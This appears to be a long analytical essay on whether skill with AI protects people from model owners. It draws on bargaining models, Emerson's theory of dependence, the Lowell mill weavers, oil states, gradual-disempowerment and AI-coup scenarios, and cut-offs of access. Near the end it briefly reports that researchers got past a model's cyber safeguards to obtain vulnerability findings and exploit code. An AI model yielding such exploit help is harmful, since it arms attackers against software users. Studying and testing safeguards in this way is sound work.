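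- *Contextual use* means using AI for one's own purposes, with an understanding of what shaped its answer, and treating it as a partner in thinking instead of an authority.
- *Critical interrogation* means asking how a system came to frame a question as it did, whose views it leaves out and where its knowledge is thin. One technique is counter-prompting, in which a user asks for the dominant view, then a dissenting view, then what is missing from the training data.
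- *Participatory governance* means knowing who regulates and profits from AI, and being able to act on that through public consultations, unions or community groups.

Critical interrogation is a demanding form of judging skill, but counter-prompting is limited because a model may be unable to identify what its training data lacked, and the user is relying on the owner's product to expose the owner's choices. Participatory governance could also reduce the owner's power, because people who act together can change the terms on which they get AI. Lund and Teel's example is the consultation on the EU's AI Act, which drew over 400 responses, a modest number for a law covering about 450 million people.

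Building skill is not listed separately among the three abilities. A graduate of such a course might understand a model owner's power well and still be unable to work without the model. Lund and Teel's paper is also purely conceptual. They leave testing their framework to later work, so nobody yet knows whether students taught this way would be less dependent. Data & Society's *Building Civic Strength for an AI Era* (2026) announces a programme with a similar aim, which treats AI as a part of civic life in which people have rights and can act collectively.

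### Who sets the terms of use

Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) doubt that individual skill is the right thing to discuss. In *Artificial Power*, a report for the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the large technology companies, they prefer to ask whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society than whether ChatGPT is useful. Their main reason is that AI is mostly "used on us, not by us". Employers use it to set wages, shops to set prices, and agencies to decide who gets benefits. The people affected often can't see the system or refuse it, and skill with a chatbot doesn't give them a right of appeal.

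The AI Now Institute also describes how customers get AI without choosing it. Cloud companies add AI features to the office software that businesses already use and then raise the price. This works because customers already rely on the software, and it doesn't require anyone to be skilled with AI. The report is less convincing where it dismisses the technology as unreliable and short of profitable uses, and those claims have become less plausible since it was published. Its argument about power doesn't depend on them, because the better AI works, the more people stand to lose when someone else sets the terms.

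The AI Now Institute proposes two remedies. The first is simple legal bans on the most harmful uses, so that the public decides whether and where AI is acceptable. The second is bargaining by organised workers. Nurses at the American health company Kaiser Permanente stopped the introduction of a system that underestimated how ill patients were and how many nurses they needed, and won a committee to oversee it. In Pennsylvania, a union of state employees negotiated a worker board to oversee generative AI tools. New America's *Working People Need Standing to Shape the AI Economy* (2026) likewise relies on worker and community organisations that can take part in the key decisions.

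Skill played some part in the nurses' success. They could tell that the system was wrong because they knew nursing, a kind of judging skill that no course on prompts would have taught them. They could act on that knowledge because they had a union. Their opponent was their employer, and getting a model owner to change its terms for everybody would be much harder.

### Better off and more dependent

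The best reply to this argument is that the benefits of AI may be worth the dependence. Lund and Teel themselves accept that AI gives people of modest means access to legal research, medical information and financial analysis that used to require an expensive professional. Someone who gains that much from a supplier may be better off than before, even though they now have more to lose.

The translator's figures support the reply. If she had lost the first model before her year of practice, she could have switched to a rival's, worth $8,500 a year to her after the cost of switching. She would still have that $8,500 option if she lost the model after the year, even if her skill works with only one product, and she would already have benefited from the year's work.

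That holds only if she keeps her old abilities and doesn't commit herself to the higher income. Suppose that after several years of relying on AI, she could earn $10,000 a year less without it than she used to. If the first model then disappeared, the $8,500 from the rival would still leave her $1,500 a year worse off than if she had never used AI.

People who reply that dependence is a good bargain also concede the point about power, since they are not claiming that skill protects people from the owner. A bargain that is good for each user can also do political harm that no single user takes into account. A government that wants to discipline a model owner has to consider what happens if the owner responds by suspending its service. That threat is empty when only a few hobbyists use the model, but it could make a government back down when most of the workforce has become good at using it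 and has nothing comparable to turn to.

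## The case that skill protects only people who have an alternative supplier

The hope that AI skill spreads power and the fear that it deepens dependence could both be right, about different people. People benefit from their skill on good terms only if they can take it to another supplier. Otherwise, they have to accept whatever terms their present supplier sets. This view has no standard statement, and campaigners for open models and data portability mostly take it for granted. Its theory comes partly from economists' models of bargaining and partly from Emerson's *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), which makes a person's alternatives half of the definition of dependence.

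### One user and one owner

Suppose a model is worth $v$ a year to a user and her best alternative is worth $o$. To keep the sum simple, neither costs anything to run and she can switch for free. A deal with the owner makes the two of them better off by $v - o$ in total, because without one she would use the alternative and the owner would get nothing. If they split that evenly, the owner's half is the price she pays:

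$$p = \frac{v-o}{2}$$

She keeps $v - p$, which works out at $(v+o)/2$. If the owner later cuts her off, she falls back on $o$ and loses

$$\frac{v+o}{2} - o = \frac{v-o}{2},$$

the same amount as the price.

| User | $v$ | $o$ | Price | What she keeps | Loss if the owner withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 20 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Skilled, no alternative | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
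| Skilled, with an open-weight model worth 80 | 100 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 10 |

Skill adds 80 to what the owner's model is worth to her. If she has no alternative, she keeps 40 of that and the owner collects the other 40 through a higher price. If her skill also makes an open-weight model worth 80 to her, she keeps all of it. She doesn't even have to use the open-weight model. She goes on paying 10 for the better one, and the price stays low because she could leave. (The figure of 80 is an assumption, and whether real open-weight models come that close is a separate question.)

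When skill changes both values, her loss changes by $(\Delta v - \Delta o)/2$, where $\Delta v$ and $\Delta o$ are the increases in $v$ and $o$. So skill lowers dependence only if it raises the alternative's value more than it raises the value of the owner's model. This condition is demanding because equal gains don't meet it. The skilled user with the open-weight model gained 80 on both and was far better off than the beginner, but exactly as dependent.

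Skill that multiplies the value of every model by the same factor fails the test. Suppose the owner's model is worth 20 to someone and a rival's is worth 10, so that she keeps 15 and would lose 5. If practice makes both models five times as valuable, they are worth 100 and 50, and she keeps 75 and would lose 25. Her loss is five times larger in dollars but still a third of what she keeps, so whether she has become more dependent depends on which measure one uses.

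Skill at building passes this test most easily. A beginner who learns to run an open-weight model worth 15 gets nothing extra from the owner's model, and her possible loss falls from 10 to 2.5. Skill at judging models can also pass if it lets her see that a cheaper model is good enough for most of her work.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Hardly anyone negotiates the price of a chatbot subscription. The owner sets a price, and people either pay it or go without. If the price is 10, a skilled user with no alternative keeps 90 instead of the 50 she would keep under bargaining. She is better off, but she would also lose 90 instead of 50 if the owner cut off her access.

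A posted price is the same for everyone, which also means that one person's alternative doesn't lower what she pays. The owner will lower the price only if many users have an alternative. Suppose every user values the owner's model at 100, and some of them have an alternative worth 80. The owner can charge 20 and keep everybody, or charge 100 and keep only those without an alternative. The low price brings in more money only if over 80% of users have the alternative. Below that share, the owner earns more by letting those users leave and charging the rest 100. Above it, even people who never learned to use anything else get the low price. The cutoff is less sharp in real markets, but this is the best argument on the conditional view for caring how widespread a skill is, and the relevant skill is using the alternative.

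An owner with many users also has more bargaining power. In the one-to-one bargain, the owner loses as much as the user does if they fail to agree. An owner with a million such users loses only a millionth of its revenue by dropping one, so it can refuse to split the gains evenly and make a final offer that leaves the user barely better off than she would be without it. A user with no alternative then keeps almost nothing, while one with an open-weight model worth 80 still keeps 80. The alternative guarantees her that minimum however badly the bargaining goes, so it is most valuable to people with the least bargaining power.

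The alternative also has to work on the day the owner withdraws access. The skilled user who keeps 90 by falling back on an open-weight model loses only 10. If both models fail together, she loses 90, nine times what the beginner could lose. If there is a one-in-four chance that whatever stops the first model also stops the second, her expected loss in a cut-off is 30 (three-quarters of 10 plus a quarter of 90). Joint failure is most likely with two hosted models that depend on the same cloud provider or government. A downloaded copy is safer if the user has suitable hardware and has already tried running it.

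### Emerson's four ways of restoring balance

Emerson identifies four ways a lopsided relation can move towards balance, because either party's wants or alternatives can change. He illustrates them with children. A and B have only each other to play with, and they take turns. Then C moves into the neighbourhood and befriends A alone. B now needs A more than A needs B, and gradually starts agreeing to whatever A proposes. B can lose interest in playing, or he can find other playmates, including C. He can also give A status, meaning admiration that makes A value his company more. Or B and C can deal with A as a pair, so that A can't play one off against the other.

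People who depend on a model owner can reduce their need for AI by keeping some work free of it. A health service, for example, might require hospitals to be able to admit and treat emergency patients without AI. In the bargaining example, if the skilled user with no alternative goes back to using AI like a beginner, her possible loss falls from 50 to 10, but so does the benefit she keeps. She gives up 40 for certain to avoid the risk of losing it later. This makes sense mainly where a sudden loss of AI would do extra damage, as in an emergency ward.

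Most people who hold this view want users to have other suppliers, which open-weight models, public models and portability rules could all help provide. *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a technical version. A router program would send each query to whichever of thousands of models suited it best, and independent "judge" models would rate the candidates on qualities such as factual accuracy, legality and bias. A user could then have many suppliers without learning many products. Several of the paper's authors work at Martian, a company that sells routing. The scheme leaves a gap, because whoever runs the router also becomes a supplier. If everyone used the same router, its operator would decide which models received any queries.

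Forming a coalition is different from finding another supplier. In Emerson's example, when B and C start playing together, each gives the other an alternative to A, which reduces A's power. They form a coalition only when they act as one in dealing with A, which increases their own power. Similarly, two ministries have alternatives if each runs an open-weight model, and they have a coalition if they negotiate a single contract and will both leave if the owner breaks it. A coalition can help even people who have no alternative. If an owner can charge isolated users 100 for a model worth 100 to each of them, and joining together forces an even split of that value, the price falls to 50. But each member would still lose 50 if the owner withdrew, so the coalition improves the terms without providing a substitute.

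Emerson seriously proposed giving status to the stronger party, even though it sounds like surrender. Prestige is easy to give, and a party that has come to value it has something to lose. A government could offer a model owner a public safety certificate or a place on the list of approved suppliers for schools, on conditions, and withdraw it if the owner broke them. The policy fails if the government is unwilling to withdraw the honour. A seat on an advisory board is riskier because it may give the owner more influence over the government than the government gains over the owner.

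Emerson also describes what he calls cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes its values so that giving in hurts less. This leaves the balance of power unchanged, though it looks like a remedy. Someone who objected to a company keeping her conversations may stop minding after a year, but the company can still make new demands. An AI course that mostly makes people comfortable with a supplier's terms has the same effect on a whole population.

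### The weavers of Lowell

On the conditional view, skill benefits people when they can take it elsewhere. James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, has studied the weavers in the cotton mills of Lowell, Massachusetts, whose case comes close to testing this. They worked on power looms that the mills owned, and their skill was worth little without a loom. Their position was roughly that of a skilled AI user who depends on a model owner, except that the mills paid the weavers, while AI users pay the model owner. Better terms for the weavers therefore meant a higher wage.

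In *More Machines or Better Machines?*, Bessen (2008) used payroll records from one weaving room of the Lawrence Company. A weaver there looked after an average of 1.84 looms in 1835 and 3.43 in 1855. Each loom produced almost the same amount of cloth per hour as before, so output per weaver rose from about 7 yards an hour to about 13. Her hourly wage rose by 9.6%.

Bessen attributes at most 0.3 percentage points of the 2.9% annual growth in output per weaver to inventions and other technical changes, and most of the rest to what weavers learned on the job. In June 1842, the Lawrence Company made the change to three looms per weaver permanent. Weavers couldn't keep up at first, so the mills slowed the looms by about 15%. About a year and a half later, the weavers had learned to manage all three at the old speed.

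Meanwhile, the company cut the piece rate, the payment for each length of cloth, to 28% below its level at the start of 1842. A weaver who ran three looms as well as she had run two made 50% more cloth but earned only about 8% more (1.5 × 0.72 = 1.08). While the looms ran 15% slower, she would have earned about 8% less than before (1.08 × 0.85 ≈ 0.92). Most of the gain from her new skill went to the mill or, through cheaper cloth, to its customers.

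Weavers' pay did rise later. *Does the historical record suggests that today's wage stagnation is temporary?* (2015), a blog post about Bessen's book *Learning by Doing*, reports that by 1900 their wages were more than twice what they had been forty years earlier. Bessen attributes the delay to the decades that mills and schools took to standardise the skills. In *Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015), he writes that factory wages stagnated until technical skills and training became standard and then rose sharply. He sees the same thing in new technologies today, because when each firm has its own version, what a worker learns in one job is worth little to other employers, so they don't bid up her pay.

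This fits the conditional view well, but the payroll records also pose a difficulty. Bessen could tell which new weavers had experience, because they started on piece rates straight away while beginners spent several weeks training on a daily wage. The company evidently recognised skill that weavers had acquired before it hired them, some of it presumably at other mills. If the skill was already partly portable in the 1840s, portability wasn't enough to raise wages much unless employers also had to compete for it. The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank that favours stronger unions, argues that technology by itself is largely neutral between workers and owners, and that employers claim a larger share when they have too much power over wages. The Lowell weavers had little power of their own. Their brief walkout over a pay cut in 1834 failed, and Bessen finds no evidence that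 they were well organised in 1842.

Skill can also lose its value with every employer at once, and then being free to change employers doesn't help. British handloom weavers had a trade that many employers wanted until the power loom arrived. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) note in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that cotton weavers' real wages failed to rise for decades, even as cotton textiles became one of Britain's largest industries. According to Knowable Magazine, handloom weavers' family earnings in two Lancashire towns fell by half in the five years from 1814, and the factories had few new jobs for them.

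Making skills portable may discourage employers from teaching them. *Technology and Learning by Factory Workers* (Bessen, 2003) reports that in the 1842 change, the mills turned from farm girls who stayed for a short time to local residents, including illiterate and Irish workers. Literate workers learned faster, but the locals stayed longer, which gave the mills more time to recover the cost of training them. An employer who pays for a general AI course risks losing the graduates to a competitor, and so has a reason to prefer a course tied to the firm's own system.

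The law also affects whether people can take a skill to another employer. *James Bessen, Learning by Doing* (Carson and Hodges, 2017), a review of Bessen's book, retells its comparison of two centres of the American computer industry in the 1970s. Courts around Boston strictly enforced agreements not to work for a competitor, while courts in Silicon Valley didn't. Programmers in Silicon Valley could therefore use what they knew at another firm soon after leaving, and Boston fell behind.

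It is hard to say how long AI skills will take to become standard. The Lawrence Company used the same looms until 1867, so weavers had decades to learn them, whereas an AI product can change several times in a year. In Bessen's modern example, graphic designers had to move from print to the web and then to phones. The best taught themselves and did very well, but the median designer's pay stagnated for thirty years. Skill in writing prompts, however, has been largely portable from the start.

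### Paying for an alternative

If people need an alternative supplier, someone has to fund one. In July 2026 Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, called for a "research commons" in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. This would be a large shared institution where scientists from universities and industry could do frontier research in the open, with frontier-scale computing, access to the best models, and money from governments, philanthropists and companies. Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons, but he objects that safety has become a reason for a few companies to decide who may work at the frontier. He cites an Anthropic policy that could quietly worsen a model's answers when a user seemed to be using it to train a competing system. The policy, which Anthropic reversed after criticism, would have worked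 rather like Boston's employment agreements, by stopping people from using what they got from one supplier to build up another.

Training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars, and Konwinski himself concedes that even a well-funded commons won't match the largest companies' budgets. He hopes scarcity will lead its researchers to new designs that the companies overlook, which is possible but not assured. By the rule from the bargaining example, a commons could protect people without equalling the companies' models, but only if it kept the gap from growing. If the best private model improves by 50 for a user and the open one by 20, her possible loss goes up by 15.

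His historical precedent doesn't remove the problem. He credits the openness of the internet to people like Vint Cerf, who helped develop the protocols, or shared rules, that let networks communicate, and Tim Berners-Lee, who designed the web. Protocols cost almost nothing to copy and stay useful for decades, but a frontier model falls behind within months, and someone has to pay to train the next one. A commons would also help researchers first. It would give the public an alternative only if it released models that ordinary people, or firms serving them, could afford to run.

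A government can serve the public directly by paying to train a model and offering it cheaply or releasing the weights, as Swiss public institutions did in 2025 with Apertus. It would have to pay for repeated training and, if it hosts the model, for running it for everyone who uses it. Supporters can reply that a public model may be worth paying for even if few people choose it. Suppose 20 million people each get $1,000 a year of value from a private model, have no alternative, and pay $500 under an even split of that value. A public model worth $600 to each of them would leave only $400 of extra value to split, which would lower the private model's price to $200. Together they would save $6 billion a year without anyone switching, so they would still gain if they paid the public model's full cost of, say, $2 billion a year.

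That reply holds only if the owner sets its price in each country according to the alternatives there. If it charges the same price worldwide, the saving disappears and the public model only protects against a cut-off. That may be reason enough to fund it, but ministers would have to defend spending $2 billion a year on a service that most voters pass over for a better one. Several countries could share the cost, but they would have to agree on what to build. A state that hosts a model also becomes a model owner, and it too could cut off citizens who rely on it.

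Rules that let people move their data between services cost taxpayers much less than creating a new supplier, because they make existing rivals better alternatives. Since 2018, EU data protection law has given people a right to take personal data they have provided to one service and move it to another. For AI, such a rule would need to cover saved conversations, the notes an assistant keeps about its user, and agent settings. The team in the earlier example faced $25,000 in switching costs to save $1,000 a month, and $15,000 of that was for rebuilding agents. If a common format cut the rebuilding cost to $5,000, the team would recover its costs in 15 months instead of 25. The other $10,000 was for the time people needed to relearn their work, which no data format would reduce by much.

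The companies would have to pay for compliance, which would burden small suppliers more than large ones, even though the rule is meant to help rivals. If regulators fix a format too early, they could also hold back better designs. A thief who got into a user's account could export the assistant's memory and take years of private notes in one file. The right also helps only people who use it in time. If a government orders the service to stop, a person who has never exported anything may no longer have an account to export from.

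## The case that skill gives no protection once AI replaces human labour

The weavers of Lowell had little power over the mills, but they had some leverage because the looms needed workers to tend them. Some writers expect AI to take even that leverage away from most people. If a company can get the same work from machines alone, its employees gain little from being free to choose between AI suppliers.

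The argument starts from the claim that governments and companies treat ordinary people well largely because they need them. Companies need people's work, and states need their taxes and military service. AI could do the work and much of the fighting, and a state could tax AI companies instead of wages. People would then have little to withhold, and without that leverage, elections and laws wouldn't protect them for long. On this view, a population could be very good at using AI and still be powerless, because its owners wouldn't need the people or their skill.

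### What a skilled worker can withhold

Skill in using AI is valuable to an employer only while AI needs a user. Drago and Laine make this point with laptops in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). A company that bought laptops for its analysts in the 2000s still needed the analysts, because nobody could give a laptop a task in plain English and wait for the result. They imagine an AI system in 2030 that does a junior employee's work faster and better for $10,000 a year. In their scenario, the company tries the system for a year and finds that keeping people involved slows it down and makes the results worse.

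An employee's leverage is roughly what the firm would lose if she walked out. Let $H$ be what she and the AI produce together, and $A$ what the AI produces without her:

$$L = \max(0,\ H - A)$$

Suppose a worker produces 100 units a day without AI. With an early model she produces 300, while the model alone produces 50. The firm would once have lost 100 units a day if she left and would now lose 250, so skill with AI has given her more bargaining power. A few years later she produces 400 with a better model, but the model alone produces 390. The firm would now lose only 10 units a day if she left, so she has almost no bargaining power even though she is more productive than ever. By Emerson's definition, the firm barely depends on her, because AI gives it another way to get nearly the same output.

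Rising pay for skilled AI users would therefore fit this argument as well as the optimistic one, at least for a while. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) present a simple model of automation in which wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do every task. They also expect people to stop acquiring skills in anticipation of automation. A student who thinks AI will be doing a job by the time she qualifies has less reason to train for it, and employers have less reason to fund her training.

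### Who would hold power instead

Kulveit and colleagues think people influence large systems such as economies and states deliberately, as when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and also because these systems can't run without them. Wages make up about 60% of American GDP and consumer spending about 70%, so companies have to hire people and please them as customers. States need officials and soldiers, who can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues believe people underestimate this second kind of influence because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

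People can lose this influence without anyone planning it, because each company automates when its competitors do, and each state when its rivals do. Attempts to fix the problem can also create a new dependence. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can still buy what they need, but their income comes from a state that no longer needs them.

Drago and Laine describe a similar loss of leverage but put more weight on who gains from it. In their account, those who own AI, land and other capital keep most of what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues consider the further possibility that even the owners eventually lose control, because AI systems make so many decisions that no executive or minister can steer the result.

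Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* (2025), an article for 80,000 Hours, is about small groups taking over the decisions that matter. Hadshar expects a mixture of causes, in which automation makes a few organisations very rich, some people may seize power outright, and the public may lose the ability to tell what is going on. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she said that Tom Davidson, her co-author on *AI-enabled coups*, sees deliberate seizures of power as more central, while she gives more weight to wealth and public understanding.

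Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, but Drago and Laine think the right technologies can keep people economically relevant. Hadshar expects governments to make some effort to share the wealth, but she worries about people who live on handouts because they can't go on strike.

### The lesson of the oil states

No country has yet replaced its workers with AI, so the nearest evidence comes from governments funded by natural resources. Drago and Laine argue that such governments have little reason to educate people they don't need to tax. The figures below for Norway, Congo and Saudi Arabia are theirs, and Hadshar gave the rough figure for Equatorial Guinea in her interview.

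| Country | State revenue from natural resources | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | about 30% | Stable democracy with a $1.7 trillion public fund |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | about a third | 73.5% of people lived on under $2.15 a day in 2024 |
| Saudi Arabia | about 75% | Monarchy that is trying to diversify its economy |
| Equatorial Guinea | about 90% | The ruling family treats the state's revenue as its own |

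Hadshar wonders whether Norway escaped the usual problems because it relies less on oil than the Gulf states do. That may be part of the reason, but Congo gets about the same share of its revenue from minerals as Norway gets from oil, and it has fared terribly. Norway was already a stable democracy with a competent civil service when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already quite democratic didn't.

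Autocracies also differ from one another. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, political scientists whom Drago and Laine quote, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 in 2010, down from 263. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt.

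A government that doesn't need its people's taxes may still look after them if strong institutions or fear of an uprising compel it to. Drago and Laine accept this but doubt that fear will work for much longer. A state with advanced AI could spot nearly every conspiracy early and use cheap autonomous drones against any that survived, and a regime that had bought off its people could always go back to repression. The comparison with oil therefore supports their conclusion only if AI also weakens institutions and the fear of an uprising. It might, but oil states aren't evidence that it will, because people still staff their armies and ministries.

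### Unequal access to the strongest systems

People could lose power well before they lose their jobs if a few others had much better AI. Davidson and colleagues warn about this danger of exclusive access. Company executives or senior officials might cite security or productivity as reasons to keep the best systems for themselves, and could then develop weapons without employing anyone who might report it.

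A model owner could also run far more copies of its AI than its subscribers use. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 a single AI project could run between 1 and 10 billion copies of a system that matches human experts, if AI can by then do as much with a given amount of computing as a brain can. Suppose the project runs 1 billion copies, while 200 million subscribers each use one copy for eight hours a day. Together, the subscribers would use the equivalent of about 67 million copies running around the clock, less than 7% of the project's total. Even if training made every subscriber three times as effective, together they would get only about a fifth as much done as the project, and their work would be split among 200 million separate purposes.

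The subscribers' copies also run on chips the company controls, so the company decides how many copies subscribers get. It has a reason not to take too many chips for its own projects, because it would lose revenue from subscribers. That reason weakens if the company can earn more by using the copies itself than by renting them out.

Hadshar notes in her 80,000 Hours article that companies already deploy some models without releasing them to the public. Restricted release can be justified. If a developer gave a hacking model like Anthropic's Mythos to fifty selected companies six months before anyone else, they could repair their software before criminals got the model. But everyone else would have to trust those companies during those months, and even a highly skilled user of last year's public model couldn't examine what the new one was doing.

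This argument is narrower than the one about labour and easier to answer with policy, because the limited sharing that Davidson and colleagues recommend would address it directly. No similar policy would restore the bargaining power of workers that employers no longer need.

### How complete the replacement has to be

Work often has bottlenecks. If AI planned every movement at a port and machines did everything except secure the containers, the people who secured them could still stop the port. They may have more bargaining power than before, because far more trade would depend on each of them. That power could last until machines can do the last essential job, but fewer and fewer people would have it. If a country of 10 million people needs only 5,000 technicians to keep its economy going, the government can pay those 5,000 very well and neglect everyone else.

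Hadshar thinks manual workers may gain bargaining power for a time, since AI may automate office work before manual work. She sees this as a possible opportunity for people to strengthen their institutions while they have that leverage. Skill with AI could have the same short-lived value, as in the example of the employee. People with this skill would need to use it to gain something that doesn't depend on their labour, such as legal rights or a share in the ownership of AI, before AI could replace them.

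But being needed has never been enough to give people power. Slave economies depended completely on enslaved people's work. Hadshar describes labour as a valuable good that nobody can take away from people, but slaveholders took it by force. Employers in the Gulf states need migrant workers, yet large numbers of those workers have very limited rights, as Hadshar herself observes. Workers gain power when employers need them and they are free to refuse, which usually takes legal protection or organisation. If law and organisation gave workers much of their power in the past, they may still give them some after the economic need declines.

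Replacing the soldiers needed to seize power may take much less automation than replacing workers across the economy. Davidson and colleagues point out that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could stop other units from intervening. A ruler who controlled a modest number of armed machines might be able to do the same, even in a country where most people still had jobs.

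Autonomous weapons also upset the old rule that cheap weapons favour ordinary people. *The Intelligence Curse* gives the example of bronze, which was so scarce that only a small elite of chariot warriors could have bronze weapons. Iron later armed whole infantries, and inequality fell. But each iron sword needed someone to hold it, so a ruler had to keep many soldiers on his side. A drone that flies itself removes that need, and its low price helps whoever can buy the most.

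Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that even artificial general intelligence wouldn't necessarily produce a bureaucracy that runs without people. If they are right, rulers will still need officials who can object or leak, so one of the restraints that Kulveit and colleagues expect to disappear will survive. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual-disempowerment scenarios, points out that these scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption looks reasonable for the next few years but is harder to defend for every kind of work.

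### Votes and laws without economic leverage

Hadshar's interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, raised the strong objection that democratic governments pay attention to retired and unemployed people, who do no paid work but can vote. Pensioners in particular do well out of democratic politics. But they live among workers who expect to retire, and no democracy has yet had an electorate in which almost nobody works.

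Hadshar imagines a country like the United States still holding elections, but with small groups within the parties choosing the candidates, helped by AI systems that favour the companies behind them. The candidates compete to offer the most generous handouts, and voters are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few people decide foreign policy and what the country invests in.

The voters in this story still have some power, since politicians have to outbid each other for their support. They get money and could in principle demand a say in how the AI companies operate, but they don't, because those companies influence which candidates are available and what voters hear about those candidates. Losing their work weakens the voters' leverage, but most of the damage to democracy in the story comes from control over information.

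Her stronger point is about a government that cancels an election. Today that could set off strikes and unrest that would badly damage the economy. Once machines do the work and staff the army, the government might suffer no material loss. A constitution would still forbid the cancellation, but enforcing it again depends on whether courts and soldiers are willing and able to resist.

### Whether skill helps people notice and organise

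Skill at judging information seems the most likely to keep its value, since a person doesn't need a job to recognise propaganda or read a law. AI can help with both. Hadshar expects it to make finding the truth much easier, but she fears that the powerful will gain more from this than everyone else. They have more data and can run millions of copies of an AI on a question, while a citizen uses one.

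The article for 80,000 Hours describes a hypothetical case in which two large AI companies plan to merge. Citizens ask their personal AI advisers about it, but most of these advisers are weaker versions of the same two companies' models, and they argue persuasively that the merger serves the national interest. Someone skilled in judging AI would at least be suspicious of the advice, and Qureshi thinks most people already would, much as they wouldn't rely on ChatGPT for an impartial view of OpenAI. But even suspicious people would need advice from a source that neither company controls to find out whether the merger is harmful.

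Hadshar also thinks some groups, such as journalists and the Supreme Court, matter more as checks on power than the public as a whole. If that is right, a few thousand people with excellent judgement, good tools and legal independence might do more to expose abuses than a national course in AI literacy would.

Noticing a problem is only useful if people can act on it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest building AI tools that help people forecast developments and bargain together. When people organise matters a great deal, because they can back their demands with a strike while employers still need them, but may have only their votes afterwards.

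### The view that institutions will set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that AI will transform society and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They think how fast people and organisations change will determine how fast the effects arrive. Their examples include medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. They want to ask how to make trials faster, rather than assume that AI will remove the obstacle or that the present system can't change.

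They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks where a computer can check the answer and on open-ended tasks. When they asked leading AI agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test regularly with better models, which is wise because such a result can go out of date within months.

If Kapoor and colleagues are right about the pace, Davidson and Hadshar's scenarios become less likely, because both are most dangerous when one group pulls ahead before anyone can react. Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would make exclusive access harder to maintain. They would rather prepare society to withstand misuse than rely mainly on making models safe, and they call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

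Slow automation is a weaker reply to Kulveit and colleagues, whose scenario is already gradual. Organisations that take thirty years to automate may end up needing people as little as those that take five. The extra time helps only if people use it to change the rules, and Kulveit and colleagues explain why that could be difficult. A law that requires a human to make certain decisions costs companies money, and the more capable AI becomes, the more they gain by evading the law or moving to a country without it. Still, thirty years includes many elections, and for most of that time employers would still need much of the labour that workers could withhold.

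### What would count as evidence

Strikes could test this argument directly. If skilled employees walk out and AI keeps output close to normal, they have lost their leverage, which supports the argument. If output falls further than it would have before AI, their skill has given them more leverage, at least for now.

Government accounts would change more slowly. Drago and Laine propose watching where states get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Drago and Laine would treat a shift towards the proportions seen in oil states as a warning. That shift wouldn't be enough evidence by itself, as Norway shows. The argument would gain much more support if governments that relied heavily on AI companies then spent less on schools or weakened voting rights, while similar governments that still relied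 on wages didn't. Kulveit and colleagues would also track AI's share of GDP and how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. So far, the long-term data are encouraging for workers, as labour's share of American GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century.

This case differs most from the conditional view over people who have an alternative supplier. The conditional view implies that someone who can run an open-weight model should keep better terms than someone tied to one company's product. If AI replaces labour, both should lose bargaining power with employers at about the same rate, because an employer can run the open-weight model too. The person with her own model might still earn money with it, but so could anyone else with the same hardware. If experts at using AI came to earn no more from a given machine than beginners did, their income would come from owning the machine, and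 their skill would no longer be worth anything.

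## What happened to skilled users when access was cut off

A cut-off is the most direct test of whether skill protects people, because users lose the model but keep what they have learned. Italy blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023, and in June 2026 a US government order left everyone without two new models for almost three weeks. In one study, ten heavy users in South Korea gave up language models for four working days.

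### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners, for defending software against attack. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models by any foreign national. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was disabling both models for all customers.

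The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. It didn't cover Americans, but they lost access too. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

The government acted after researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the tests on other models. Its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, all found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. It also reports that government researchers who tested the safeguards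 agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

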